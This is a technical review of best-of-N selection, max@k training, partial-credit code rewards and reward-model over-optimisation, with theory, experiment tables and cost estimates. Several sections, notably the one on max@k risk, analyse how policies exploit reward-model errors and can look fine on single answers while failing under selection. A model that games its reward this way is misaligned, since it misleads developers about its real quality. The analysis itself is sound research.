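Training with k = 2 helps even at k = 256. Pass@2 still gives a weight of 0.2 to a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time, while pass@8 gives it almost none. This mild preference for hard problems may be enough to protect rare solutions without losing much performance on easy ones. Walder and Karkhanis, by contrast, got the best pass@k when they trained with the same k or the nearest one available, but their tests stopped at k = 16, so the two results don't directly conflict.

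### The dispute over partial credit

Bagirov and colleagues say that partial credit, a reward equal to the share of tests passed, is crucial for training on programming problems. Before training, their model's pass@1 on CodeContests was 21.1% and its pass@128 was 54.1%. GRPO with all-or-nothing rewards lowered these scores to 9.2% and 22.7%. With partial credit, pass@1 rose to 25.7% and pass@128 fell slightly, to 51.6%.

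Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained three models on the same problems with each kind of reward and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. These are the averages over two benchmarks:

| Model and method | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, partial credit | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, partial credit |
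|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the main GRPO experiment, but it didn't consistently change pass@1, and it lowered pass@16 every time. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing rewards later.

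A program's test score is a poor measure of how close it is to being right. In one example, the task is to compute, for each entry of a grid, the product of all the other entries. One program multiplies all the entries together and divides by each one. It passes 84% of the tests, but its numbers grow so large that it runs out of time on the rest. Another program takes a more promising approach but fails more tests because of a logical error. Training with partial credit makes the model more likely to write the first program and less likely to write the second.

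Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in 392 problems where none of the sampled programs passed every test. They asked a language model to compare each program with a correct solution and judge whether it was nearly right or on the wrong track. In 57% of the problems, training would have reinforced at least one program on the wrong track and discouraged at least one that was nearly right. They also took a small training step on each problem's programs and measured how much more likely the correct solution became. The change was close to zero because the programs pulled the model in different directions.

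These experiments explain why partial credit might not help, but not why all-or-nothing rewards did so much damage in Bagirov and colleagues' run. If rewards were merely too rare, the model should have stayed close to where it started. Losing more than half of its pass@1 looks more like unstable training. Bagirov and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high as Li and colleagues', drew 8 answers per prompt instead of 16, and, in their standard settings, reused each batch for several updates instead of using it once. Li and colleagues also compared more models, so their results are the better guide. Partial credit seems unnecessary, at least when the model can already solve a reasonable share of the problems.

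Both comparisons used ordinary training, and partial credit could work differently under max@k. If one program in the batch passes every test, max@k gives little or no credit to partial successes, which should reduce the problem that Li and colleagues describe. If none does, max@k concentrates credit on the highest scorer. Some tasks had both failed programs that were nearly right and failed programs that took the wrong approach. On 36% of those tasks, a program with the wrong approach outscored every nearly right one. In those cases, max@k would reinforce the wrong approach even more strongly than ordinary training does.

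### Attempts that depend on earlier results

Max@k training assumes that the k answers are independent draws from one policy. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can be a costly restriction. Their example is almost the gambling policy from the background section, with two attempts. Suppose the safe answer earns 0.5 but fails 10% of the time, and the risky answer earns 1 a quarter of the time. The expected best reward then depends on how the attempts are organised:

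| Strategy | Expected best of two |
|---|---|
| Draw both answers from the best single mixture (38% risky) | 0.530 |
| Decide in advance to give one safe answer and one risky one | 0.588 |
| Start safe, then gamble if that worked or play safe again if it failed | 0.608 |

Best-of-N sampling corresponds to the first row. About three quarters of the possible improvement comes from giving the two attempts different roles, which a developer might approximate by using a different prompt for each. The rest comes from looking at the first result before making the second attempt.

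Poiani and colleagues also construct a case where, for large k, adapting to earlier results yields about 24% more than the best plan fixed in advance. The fixed plan can use a different policy for each attempt, so the gain over repeated draws from one policy is at least as large. An optimal strategy needs only the current state, the best reward from earlier attempts, and the reward collected so far in the current attempt.

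Their other main result concerns the cost of learning. To guarantee a policy within a given distance of the best possible max@k, a learner needs about k times as many samples as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The reason is that max@k magnifies small errors about rare successes. If an action succeeds with probability p = 1/k, an estimate of p from n samples has a standard error of roughly √(p/n). Pass@k is about k times as sensitive to p as pass@1 is, up to a constant, so the error in pass@k is proportional to

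$$k\sqrt{\frac{1}{kn}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}},$$

and n has to grow in proportion to k to keep the error fixed.

This is a worst-case result for problems with a limited number of situations and actions, and it doesn't predict how much training a language model would need. It does suggest that a developer shouldn't expect to raise k without more training, even with an estimator that uses every group of answers.

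Adaptive attempts are practical when a coding assistant can run the tests and read the errors before trying again. Bagirov and colleagues list this kind of refinement as future work. Refinement is slower than generating all the answers at once, but it may be a better use of a second attempt than generating another independent answer.

### Model size, answer length and task type

These teams used max@k to train models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models might lose less variety in ordinary training, or they might have more rare solutions to lose, and we can't tell which from these experiments. Bagirov and colleagues trained on short programs and removed the harder CodeContests problems, so their results provide little evidence about models that reason at length before answering.

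All the tasks were mathematics, programming or puzzles with checkable answers. A real system also has to pick out the correct answer from the k samples. Chow and colleagues' learned verifier did so on fewer than half of the problems where at least one sample was correct, so an extra five points of pass@16 could be worth much less to a user.

This matters most for MATH, the benchmark behind several of these results. Its problems come with an answer key, but someone with a new problem doesn't have one. Formal proofs are a better fit for max@k because a proof checker can verify an attempt without an answer key. Walder and Karkhanis give formal mathematics as a motivation for PKPO, but they didn't test PKPO on it.

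## Does selection beat RLHF when the reward model is imperfect?

Without a verifier, selection and RLHF both depend on a reward model, and both can exploit its mistakes. To compare them, we need to know how much each one improves real quality before exploiting those mistakes starts to lower it, and how quickly quality then falls.

### Best of 64 against reinforcement learning

*WebGPT* (2021) includes an early comparison. An OpenAI team first trained GPT-3 to imitate people answering questions using a web browser. They then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 human comparisons between answers. They used it for reinforcement learning with PPO and a KL penalty, and separately to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers drawn from the imitation model. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement-learning model's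 answer to the imitation model's 58% of the time.

The team didn't compare the two methods directly, but the logistic formula behind reward models gives a rough estimate. Best-of-64's 68% preference rate corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points and the reinforcement-learning model's 58% to a lead of 0.32, so Best-of-64 should beat the reinforcement-learning model about 61% of the time. Both preference rates are far below the 98% win rate that Best-of-64 has by the reward model's scores. Part of that gap comes from noise in human judgments, and the rest from the reward model's mistakes.

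*WebGPT* lists several possible reasons why selection did better. Selection uses more computation per request. Web browsing is unpredictable, so 64 attempts visit many more sites, and the reward model can evaluate what they found with hindsight. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. These advantages would remain even if the reward model were perfect. Only one reason concerns the reward model's errors. Most of its training data came from the imitation model and from Best-of-N, so it may have been less reliable on the kind of answers that reinforcement learning produces. The experiment is good evidence for selection in this setting, but much weaker evidence that selection copes better with a flawed reward model.

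Selecting among many answers from the reinforcement-learning model was hardly better than selection without reinforcement learning. The team attributed this to both steps exploiting the same reward model and to reinforcement learning making the answers less varied. They suggested adapting the training objective to Best-of-N performance, three years before Chow and colleagues did so.

### A gold reward model in place of people

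Human comparisons are too expensive for tracking how quality changes over a long optimisation run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used these to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each proxy, by Best-of-N or by PPO, and recorded the gold score throughout.

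Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{BoN}} - \beta_{\text{BoN}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the KL penalty coefficient in the RLHF objective. Roughly, α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it. Larger proxy reward models have a smaller β. The team found both formulas by trial and error, but they chose the Best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

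The formulas imply that overshooting the peak is much easier in reinforcement learning than in Best-of-N. The Best-of-N curve is a parabola in d, so it is flat near the top. If true reward peaks at N = 100, the formula gives 92% of the maximum gain at both N = 16 and N = 1,000. The gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak, which would take about five million samples. In reinforcement learning, it disappears at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. But Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A run would therefore lose its entire gain after only 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak.

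As KL divergence from the starting policy grows, reinforcement learning improves and over-optimises more slowly than Best-of-N. Best-of-N searches close to the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning moves away from the policy produced by the previous step. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare methods, since a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold score. When they compared the methods at the same proxy score, the two looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but eventually peaked at a higher gold score than Best-of-N.

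Selection gets more true reward per nat, but reinforcement learning reached the better final result in this experiment. In *WebGPT*, human judges preferred the results of selection. The studies may disagree because Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on 90,000 noise-free labels, several times the number of noisy human labels in the earlier work, and because their policy didn't interact with an unpredictable web. Neither study shows that one method is better in general.

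They also found that the KL penalty, the usual protection against over-optimisation in RLHF, raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement-learning experiments without a penalty.

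For true reward to eventually fall, the reward model's errors must get worse on unfamiliar answers. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then keep rewarding length when extra text no longer helps. Random noise can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then a higher proxy score still means a higher true reward on average, though true reward rises by less than the proxy score.

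The design's main weakness is that the gold model may share errors with the proxies, since all are fine-tuned from similar models. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people want. Real over-optimisation could therefore be worse than in these curves, though the team saw visually similar curves in WebGPT's environment.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

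Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

Their derivation treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others. Even a policy that always picked the best of those answers could gain only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations, which is roughly how far the maximum of 2M draws lies above the average. If only a fraction p of the answers suits a given prompt, pM replaces M. The other limit, √(2K), is the familiar one from staying close to the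 base policy.

In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one mostly lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors. Under the formula, adding data alone raises the ceiling slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and, for each proxy, found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and fitted the smallest proxy slightly better when labels were noisy. These results are strong evidence that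 gains grow very slowly with data. The evidence for the square root is weaker and comes mainly from the two larger proxies.

The theory describes an upper limit and doesn't explain why true reward falls in practice. Its ideal reward model scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data. Optimising harder against such a score never lowers the expected true reward, so the decline must come from the ways a trained reward model departs from this ideal.

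The same pattern held when the team replaced Best-of-N with exponential reweighting, the exact solution of the RLHF problem. They approximated this solution by reweighting samples, without training a policy. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the extra KL divergence Gao and colleagues saw in reinforcement learning comes from the training process and not from RLHF's target distribution.

### Why the regret of Best-of-N grows with N

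Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the decline for selection mathematically. Let r be the reward model's score and R the true reward, both between 0 and R_max. They measure the reward model's error by its average squared size on answers from the base policy:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[(r(x,y)-R(x,y))^2\big].$$

They compare Best-of-N with some better policy π†, and call the difference in average true reward the regret. How hard it is to match π† depends on the base policy's coverage of it,

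$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\dagger}\left[\frac{\pi^\dagger(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right].$$

C is 1 if π† is the base policy itself, and 100 if π† gives only the best 1% of the base policy's answers. A large C means the base policy rarely produces what π† produces.

Once N is large enough compared with C, the regret of Best-of-N is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R_{\max}\, C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

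The first term is the loss from drawing too few answers, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from over-optimisation. We can bound it because Best-of-N makes an answer at most N times as likely as the base policy does. The average squared error on selected answers is therefore at most Nε², so the average error is at most √N ε.

This second term reflects a real danger. If the reward model is exactly right on 99% of answers and overrates the other 1% by 0.1, ε is only 0.01. But the best of 100 draws includes at least one overrated answer 63% of the time, and if that answer wins, the user can lose nearly 0.1 of true reward. Huang and colleagues prove that for every N there is a problem in which the loss is about this large.

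Tuning N helps only up to a point. With the best N, the guarantee for Best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, while the best possible guarantee for any method is proportional to ε. Cutting the reward model's error to one eighth would therefore improve the Best-of-N guarantee by a factor of four and the ideal one by a factor of eight. The right N also varies by prompt, and a developer usually can't tell where over-optimisation begins.

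However, best-of-N reaches the ideal rate if no answer is much more likely under π† than under the base policy. This holds for right-or-wrong rewards. If the base policy is correct with probability p, restricting it to correct answers makes each of them exactly 1/p times as likely.

### A pessimistic selection rule

Huang and colleagues' alternative uses the reward model more cautiously. It aims for the distribution

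$$\pi_\beta(y|x) = \pi_0(y|x)\,\max\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta},\; 0\right),$$

in which an answer's weight rises in a straight line with its score and is zero below a cutoff λ. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw N answers, score them, and choose λ so that their weights average 1.
2. Draw new answers one at a time and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first accepted answer, or an ordinary draw if the procedure accepts none of the N.

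The setting β limits how much weight any answer can get, so N now affects only how accurately the procedure samples from this distribution. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely as under the base policy. With the same β, the RLHF optimum uses exponential weights and can make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the RLHF optimum can also miss the ideal guarantee no matter how β is chosen, so replacing Best-of-N with RLHF would not solve the problem even if RLHF were executed perfectly.

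For the pessimistic rule, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \beta\, C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, and the total matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant. The bound holds for every sufficiently large N. Quality can still fall as N grows if it starts above the bound, but it can't fall below it. Choosing the ideal β requires knowing C and ε, so this method needs tuning too.

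The team compared the pessimistic rule with Best-of-N on mathematics problems, using Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and four public reward models. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single answer:

| Reward model | GSM8K, Best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, Best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
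| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The clearest difference is with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where Best-of-N gave worse answers than no selection. Most of the other differences are within the error margins, about one point on GSM8K and four on MATH. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because the team used the rule's best β but fixed N at 8,192. The small differences are not surprising, because the theory predicts that a well-tuned Best-of-N is close to optimal on right-or-wrong tasks like these.

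### Judging by win rate instead

Sriraman and Block reach their more favourable conclusion about Best-of-N by measuring regret in win rate. Let ε_pw be roughly how often the reward model misranks two answers from the base policy. Their measure of coverage is

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\max\!\left(\frac{\pi^\dagger(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} - M,\; 0\right)\right],$$

the share of the better policy π† that remains out of reach if no answer may become more than M times as likely as under the base policy.

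Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret of Best-of-N is then at most N ε_pw + ℰ_N, where the first term grows with N and the second shrinks. Sriraman and Block prove that no method based on sampling and scoring can guarantee regret lower than the smallest value of M ε_pw + ℰ_M over all M. Best-of-N with a well-tuned N is therefore optimal up to a logarithm.

The earlier example shows why the two papers disagree. Overrating 1% of answers by 0.1 can noticeably reduce the average true reward of the selected answer, but the effect on the win rate depends on how many other answers the overrated ones move past. A shift of 0.1 rarely changes the outcome of a comparison when the true rewards of most answers are far apart, but it can turn many wins into losses when most answers are nearly tied. Squared error and ranking error therefore don't bound each other. A reward model that doubles every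 true score has a large squared error but ranks every pair correctly, while one that adds tiny random errors to nearly tied answers has a small squared error but gets many rankings wrong.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate over the base policy |
| Error of the reward model | Average squared error of its scores | Disagreement about which of two answers is better |
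| Best-of-N with the best N | Suboptimal in general, near-optimal for right-or-wrong rewards | Optimal up to a logarithm |
| Best-of-N with N too large | Over-optimises | Over-optimises |
| Remedy | Weights that rise linearly with the score | A random choice among the top-scoring fraction |

Each set of theorems is correct under its own assumptions, and the two agree for right-or-wrong rewards. The choice between them depends on the application. Win rate is a poor guide when rare mistakes do serious harm. A medical assistant that gives dangerous advice once in a thousand replies loses almost nothing in win rate, because each of those replies counts as only one loss. Average true reward can reflect the size of the harm.

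Sriraman and Block also give a simple way to stop over-optimisation, which is to draw N answers and return one at random from the top N/M, where M is a chosen number. With M = 16 and N = 1,600, the user gets a random answer from the top 100. As N grows with M fixed at 16, the output approaches a random draw from the highest-scoring sixteenth of the base policy's answers, so a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 reaches the user at most about 16 times in 10,000. If the reward model always scored flawed answers highest, plain Best-of-N with 10,000 draws would return one 63% of the time.

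The limiting distribution is the same as that of rewind-and-repeat with a threshold set separately for each prompt. For M = 16, it wins 96.9% of comparisons by the reward model's scores, at 2.77 nats from the base policy. Best-of-16 wins 94.1% at 1.84 nats. The regret of the new rule is at most a constant times

$$\mathcal{E}_M + M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac{1}{N},$$

so increasing N never weakens the guarantee. M still needs tuning, and for this reason Sriraman and Block expect plain Best-of-N to remain the more common choice. They also prove that the pessimistic rule can be worse than theirs by any factor when success means win rate. All of this is theory, and they report no experiments with the new rule.

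### Regularised and tempered selection

Other remedies change the score that determines the winner. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a bonus for resembling the other samples:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i} \left[ r(x,y_i) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} U(y_i,y_j) \right].$$

U is the similarity in meaning between two answers, computed from their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. The rule is ordinary Best-of-N when β = 0, but when β is very large it ignores the reward model and returns the most typical answer. The idea is that an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model often looks unlike the rest.

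Jinnai and colleagues found that a KL-style penalty based on each answer's probability usually didn't improve on Best-of-N, though it seems the more natural choice. Probabilities are a noisy measure of how unusual an answer is. "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" mean the same thing and have nearly identical embeddings, but KL treats them as completely different texts.

They tested the method on two sets of conversational prompts with up to 128 samples, using weak reward models whose rankings had a correlation of only 0.32 to 0.40 with a stronger model's. The regularised rule outperformed both Best-of-N and the pure similarity rule in a wide range of settings. Models trained with DPO on answers it selected also did better than those trained on answers from plain Best-of-N. Such a rule can be needed even at quite small N. Jinnai and colleagues saw quality fall beyond N = 32 when the reward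 model had little training data, and they cite earlier work in which 25% label noise caused a decline beyond N = 16.

The similarity bonus works somewhat like a majority vote, so on hard problems it would probably favour a common mistake over a rare correct answer.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, adjust how much the selection relies on the base model as well as on the reward model. They aim for a distribution proportional to

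$$\pi_0(y|x)^{a}\, \exp\big(b\, r(x,y)\big).$$

The exponent a acts like a temperature setting. Values above 1 favour answers that have high probability under the base model, and values below 1 reduce the base model's influence. The weight b sets how much the reward model counts. The formula can include several models, each with its own weight. The method fits the weights on 200 examples with known answers, then draws samples from the base model and selects among them using the combined score.

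One experiment used multiple-choice science questions and an artificial reward model with a chosen error rate. Following the reward model alone was only as accurate as the reward model itself. The calibrated combination gave it less weight as it got worse, and accuracy fell gradually towards that of the base model. When the reward model was wrong more often than random guessing would be, the fitted b became negative, so the method counted against the answer that the reward model scored highest.

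The second experiment combined four small language models on GSM8K. The table gives average accuracy with 20 to 200 samples per problem. The last column uses the highest combined score, and the Best-of-N column shows the strongest of several scoring rules:

| Model that writes the answers | Single answer | Best-of-N | Calibrated combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
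| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The method scored 1.4 to 3.4 points higher than the best version of Best-of-N with the three weaker models, but did not improve on it with the strongest. It selects answers by how likely each language model finds them, not with a reward model trained on human preferences. Much of the gain for the weaker models seems to come from a stronger judge. When Gemma-3 wrote the answers, the fitted weight on Phi-3.5 was more than three times as large as any other. The method also needs examples with known answers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only question answering and mathematics. Open-ended conversation would require human judgments for calibration.

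### The risk in max@k training

The theory above assumes a fixed base policy, which limits how often a flawed answer can appear. Max@k training with a learned reward model removes this limit because it can make flawed answers more common before selection. The argument below is an inference from the max@k gradient, not an experimental result.

Suppose ordinary answers' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a rare flawed answer scores 1.5. With k = 16, the highest score among the other 15 answers averages about 0.94. An ordinary answer that scores 1 therefore raises the maximum by about 0.06, while the flawed answer raises it by about 0.56, so max@k training gives the flawed answer nine times as much credit. In ordinary training with the average score as the baseline, their advantages are 0.5 and 1.0, so the flawed answer gets only twice as much. Max@k training concentrates on the highest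 scores, where a reward model's worst overestimates are likely to be.

The pressure to give flawed answers weakens as they become common, since a second one in the same set adds nothing to the maximum. A policy trained with max@16 might therefore give flawed answers only 20% of the time, while ordinary training would keep making them more likely. But at that rate, a set of 16 contains at least one flawed answer 97% of the time, and the same reward model would then select it. The policy could look acceptable when a developer tests single answers and still fail almost every time under best-of-16 selection, which it was trained for.

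A KL penalty or stopping training earlier would limit the damage. A more reliable training reward would address the cause. Chow and colleagues' objective, for example, penalises winners that the selector overrates. Using a different reward model for the final selection would help only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Huang and colleagues point out that training for Best-of-N prepares the policy for a selection rule that can itself be suboptimal. They leave open how to design training and selection together.

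## What selection costs at inference and in training

Best-of-N replaces the one-off cost of a training run with a cost on every request. For one served answer, the developer pays

$$C_N = c_{\text{prompt}} + N\,(c_{\text{gen}} + c_{\text{score}}),$$

where the three terms on the right are the costs of reading the prompt, writing one answer and scoring one answer. The prompt term appears only once because the model stores its intermediate results for the prompt, and all N answers can start from them. Suppose a user wants a 300-token summary of a 10,000-token document. With a shared prompt, 16 summaries take 14,800 tokens of processing, compared with 164,800 if the model reads the document afresh each time. A customer who sends 16 separate requests to someone else's model may still pay for the document 16 times.

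The compute needed for scoring depends on the scorer. Unit tests usually take little, and a reward model processes each answer without generating text. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* that a language model that reasons about the candidates before choosing can use as much compute as generating another answer.

### Waiting time and memory

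Total computation grows in proportion to N, but waiting time doesn't have to. The samples are independent, so a developer with enough hardware can generate them all at once. The user then waits for the slowest sample and for the scoring. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which can show its first words immediately, Best-of-N can't show anything until it has picked an answer.

Memory limits how many answers a GPU can generate at once, because the stored results for each unfinished answer grow with every token. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) could fit 120 answers on one 80-gigabyte GPU using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Best-of-480 therefore took either four GPUs or four times as long on one.

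### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a training run costs 10,000 GPU-hours, a generation costs 0.001 and a scoring costs 0.0001. Selection and the trained model both read the prompt once, so that cost cancels out. Best-of-16 costs 16 × 0.0011 = 0.0176 GPU-hours per answer, while a single answer from the trained model costs 0.001. The difference is 0.0166, so a trained model that matched the quality of Best-of-16 would pay for itself after about 600,000 answers. In general, the break-even point is

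$$\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{(N-1)\,c_{\text{gen}} + N\,c_{\text{score}}}.$$

| N that training matches | Extra cost of selection per answer (GPU-hours) | Answers before training pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0034 | 2.9 million |
| 16 | 0.0166 | 600,000 |
| 64 | 0.0694 | 144,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.099 | 9,100 |

The case for training is also stronger when the judge uses a lot of compute. If scoring a response took as much compute as generating one, the figure for N = 16 would fall to about 320,000.

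Selection has an advantage when the reward changes often, because training has to be repeated after each change. A company that updates its reward model every month would have to serve more than 600,000 answers a month, or about 20,000 a day, for training to be cheaper than Best-of-16.

The N at which best-of-N matches a training run is the hardest number to estimate. Sun and colleagues give 4 to 128 as practical values but say that 1,000 to 60,000 may be necessary to compete with the best training methods. But in the WebGPT experiment, choosing among 64 answers did better than reinforcement learning. The break-even point changes by a factor of about 16 between N = 64 and N = 1,000, so developers should measure N for their own model and reward rather than rely on a published figure. A large N may also be a poor target, because returns diminish and an imperfect reward model can make the selected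 answers worse.

### Stopping weak answers early

A reward model can often identify a poor answer before it is finished. Speculative rejection, a method from Sun and colleagues, uses this to start far more answers than the GPU could hold at full length. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the method drops a fixed fraction of them, such as the lowest-scoring half. The rest continue until they finish or memory fills up again. The method then returns the completed answer with the highest score.

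In one experiment, 1,000 answers to a single prompt were each scored after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every answer that scored lower at 256 tokens than the eventual winner did would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still produced the same final choice. This figure measures the avoidable generation for that prompt rather than the method's actual savings, because the method can't know at 256 tokens which answer will win.

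In the main experiment, which used the base version of Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection on one GPU reached rewards that Best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match, with similar waiting times. The gain was smaller for the version trained to follow instructions, whose shorter answers leave fewer chances to reject. When GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from each method with those from Best-of-120, speculative rejection won 66.2% of the time and Best-of-3,840 won 62.9%, averaged over three models, although Best-of-3,840 was ahead on Mistral-7B.

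Some of the speedup may come from better engineering. The team wrote an efficient system for their own method but ran Best-of-N with a standard library function, and they acknowledge that the library's inefficiency partly explains one of their largest speedups.

The savings would also be much smaller at ordinary values of N, where memory isn't the constraint. If a developer starts 16 answers and stops the worst eight halfway through, the run takes the equivalent of 12 full generations, plus 24 scorings including the early check. At the example's rates, the total is 0.0144 GPU-hours instead of 0.0176, or 18% less. The method also needs a scorer that can judge unfinished work, which rules out unit tests because half a program normally fails them all.

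### Giving harder prompts more samples

A fixed N is too high for some prompts and too low for others. If the base policy gives a good answer with probability γ, then

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

draws are enough to include a good one with probability at least 1 − ε, as Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, note. For a 95% chance, that means 6 draws when γ is one half, 60 when it is 5% and 300 when it is 1%.

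However, γ is unknown until the model has tried the prompt. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) illustrates a solution with two prompts, one that the model solves 95% of the time and one that it solves 5%. With 25 draws each, the expected number solved is 1.72. If each prompt gets 10 draws first and any unsolved prompt then gets the remaining 30, the expected number rises to 1.87 for the same total of 50 draws.

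The method extends this to reward scores. It first divides three quarters of the draws evenly across a batch of prompts and uses the results to estimate each prompt's distribution of scores. From that distribution, it calculates how much another draw would be expected to raise the prompt's best score so far. It then assigns the remaining draws one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest expected gain.

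Raman and colleagues tested the method on batches of five prompts, with an average of 120 answers per prompt, using 12 combinations of language model and reward model. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it beat an even split of the same budget in 54% to 62% of comparisons for a typical batch, where 50% would mean no advantage. They also report that it was competitive with even splits that used 20% more samples.

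That 20% is probably too generous. The measure behind it adds up the probabilities of matching or beating even splits of every size up to 240 answers per prompt, and the method scores about 150. But an even split of 120 would itself score more than 120, because it sometimes beats larger budgets by luck. If the answers' scores follow a bell curve and the draws are independent, it would get roughly 130. The method also has to wait for one round of answers before starting the next, and it needs several prompts at once, which a service answering a single user may not have.

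Adaptive sampling can reduce the number of samples only slightly when N is low. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets a separate sample budget for each mathematics problem. In four reported combinations of model and benchmark, it used an average of 6.85 to 7.88 samples per problem, 1.4% to 14.4% fewer than always drawing eight.

### Choosing N from logged answers

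Many companies have records of single answers and how users responded to them. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to estimate how well Best-of-N would do at each N before anyone deploys it.

The method relies on the formula for the Best-of-N distribution, in which an answer's weight depends only on its rank. The developer draws extra answers to each logged prompt, scores them and ranks the logged answer among them. The average of the users' responses, weighted by the formula, estimates the true quality of Best-of-N. To reduce noise, the method starts from a model's predictions of the responses and uses the weighted log only to correct errors in those predictions. The same extra answers work for every N, but each prompt needs at least N − 1 of them, where N is the largest value considered.

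The cautious version of the method chooses N based on the lower end of a confidence interval for the improvement over a single answer. If no N shows a clear improvement, it uses a single answer.

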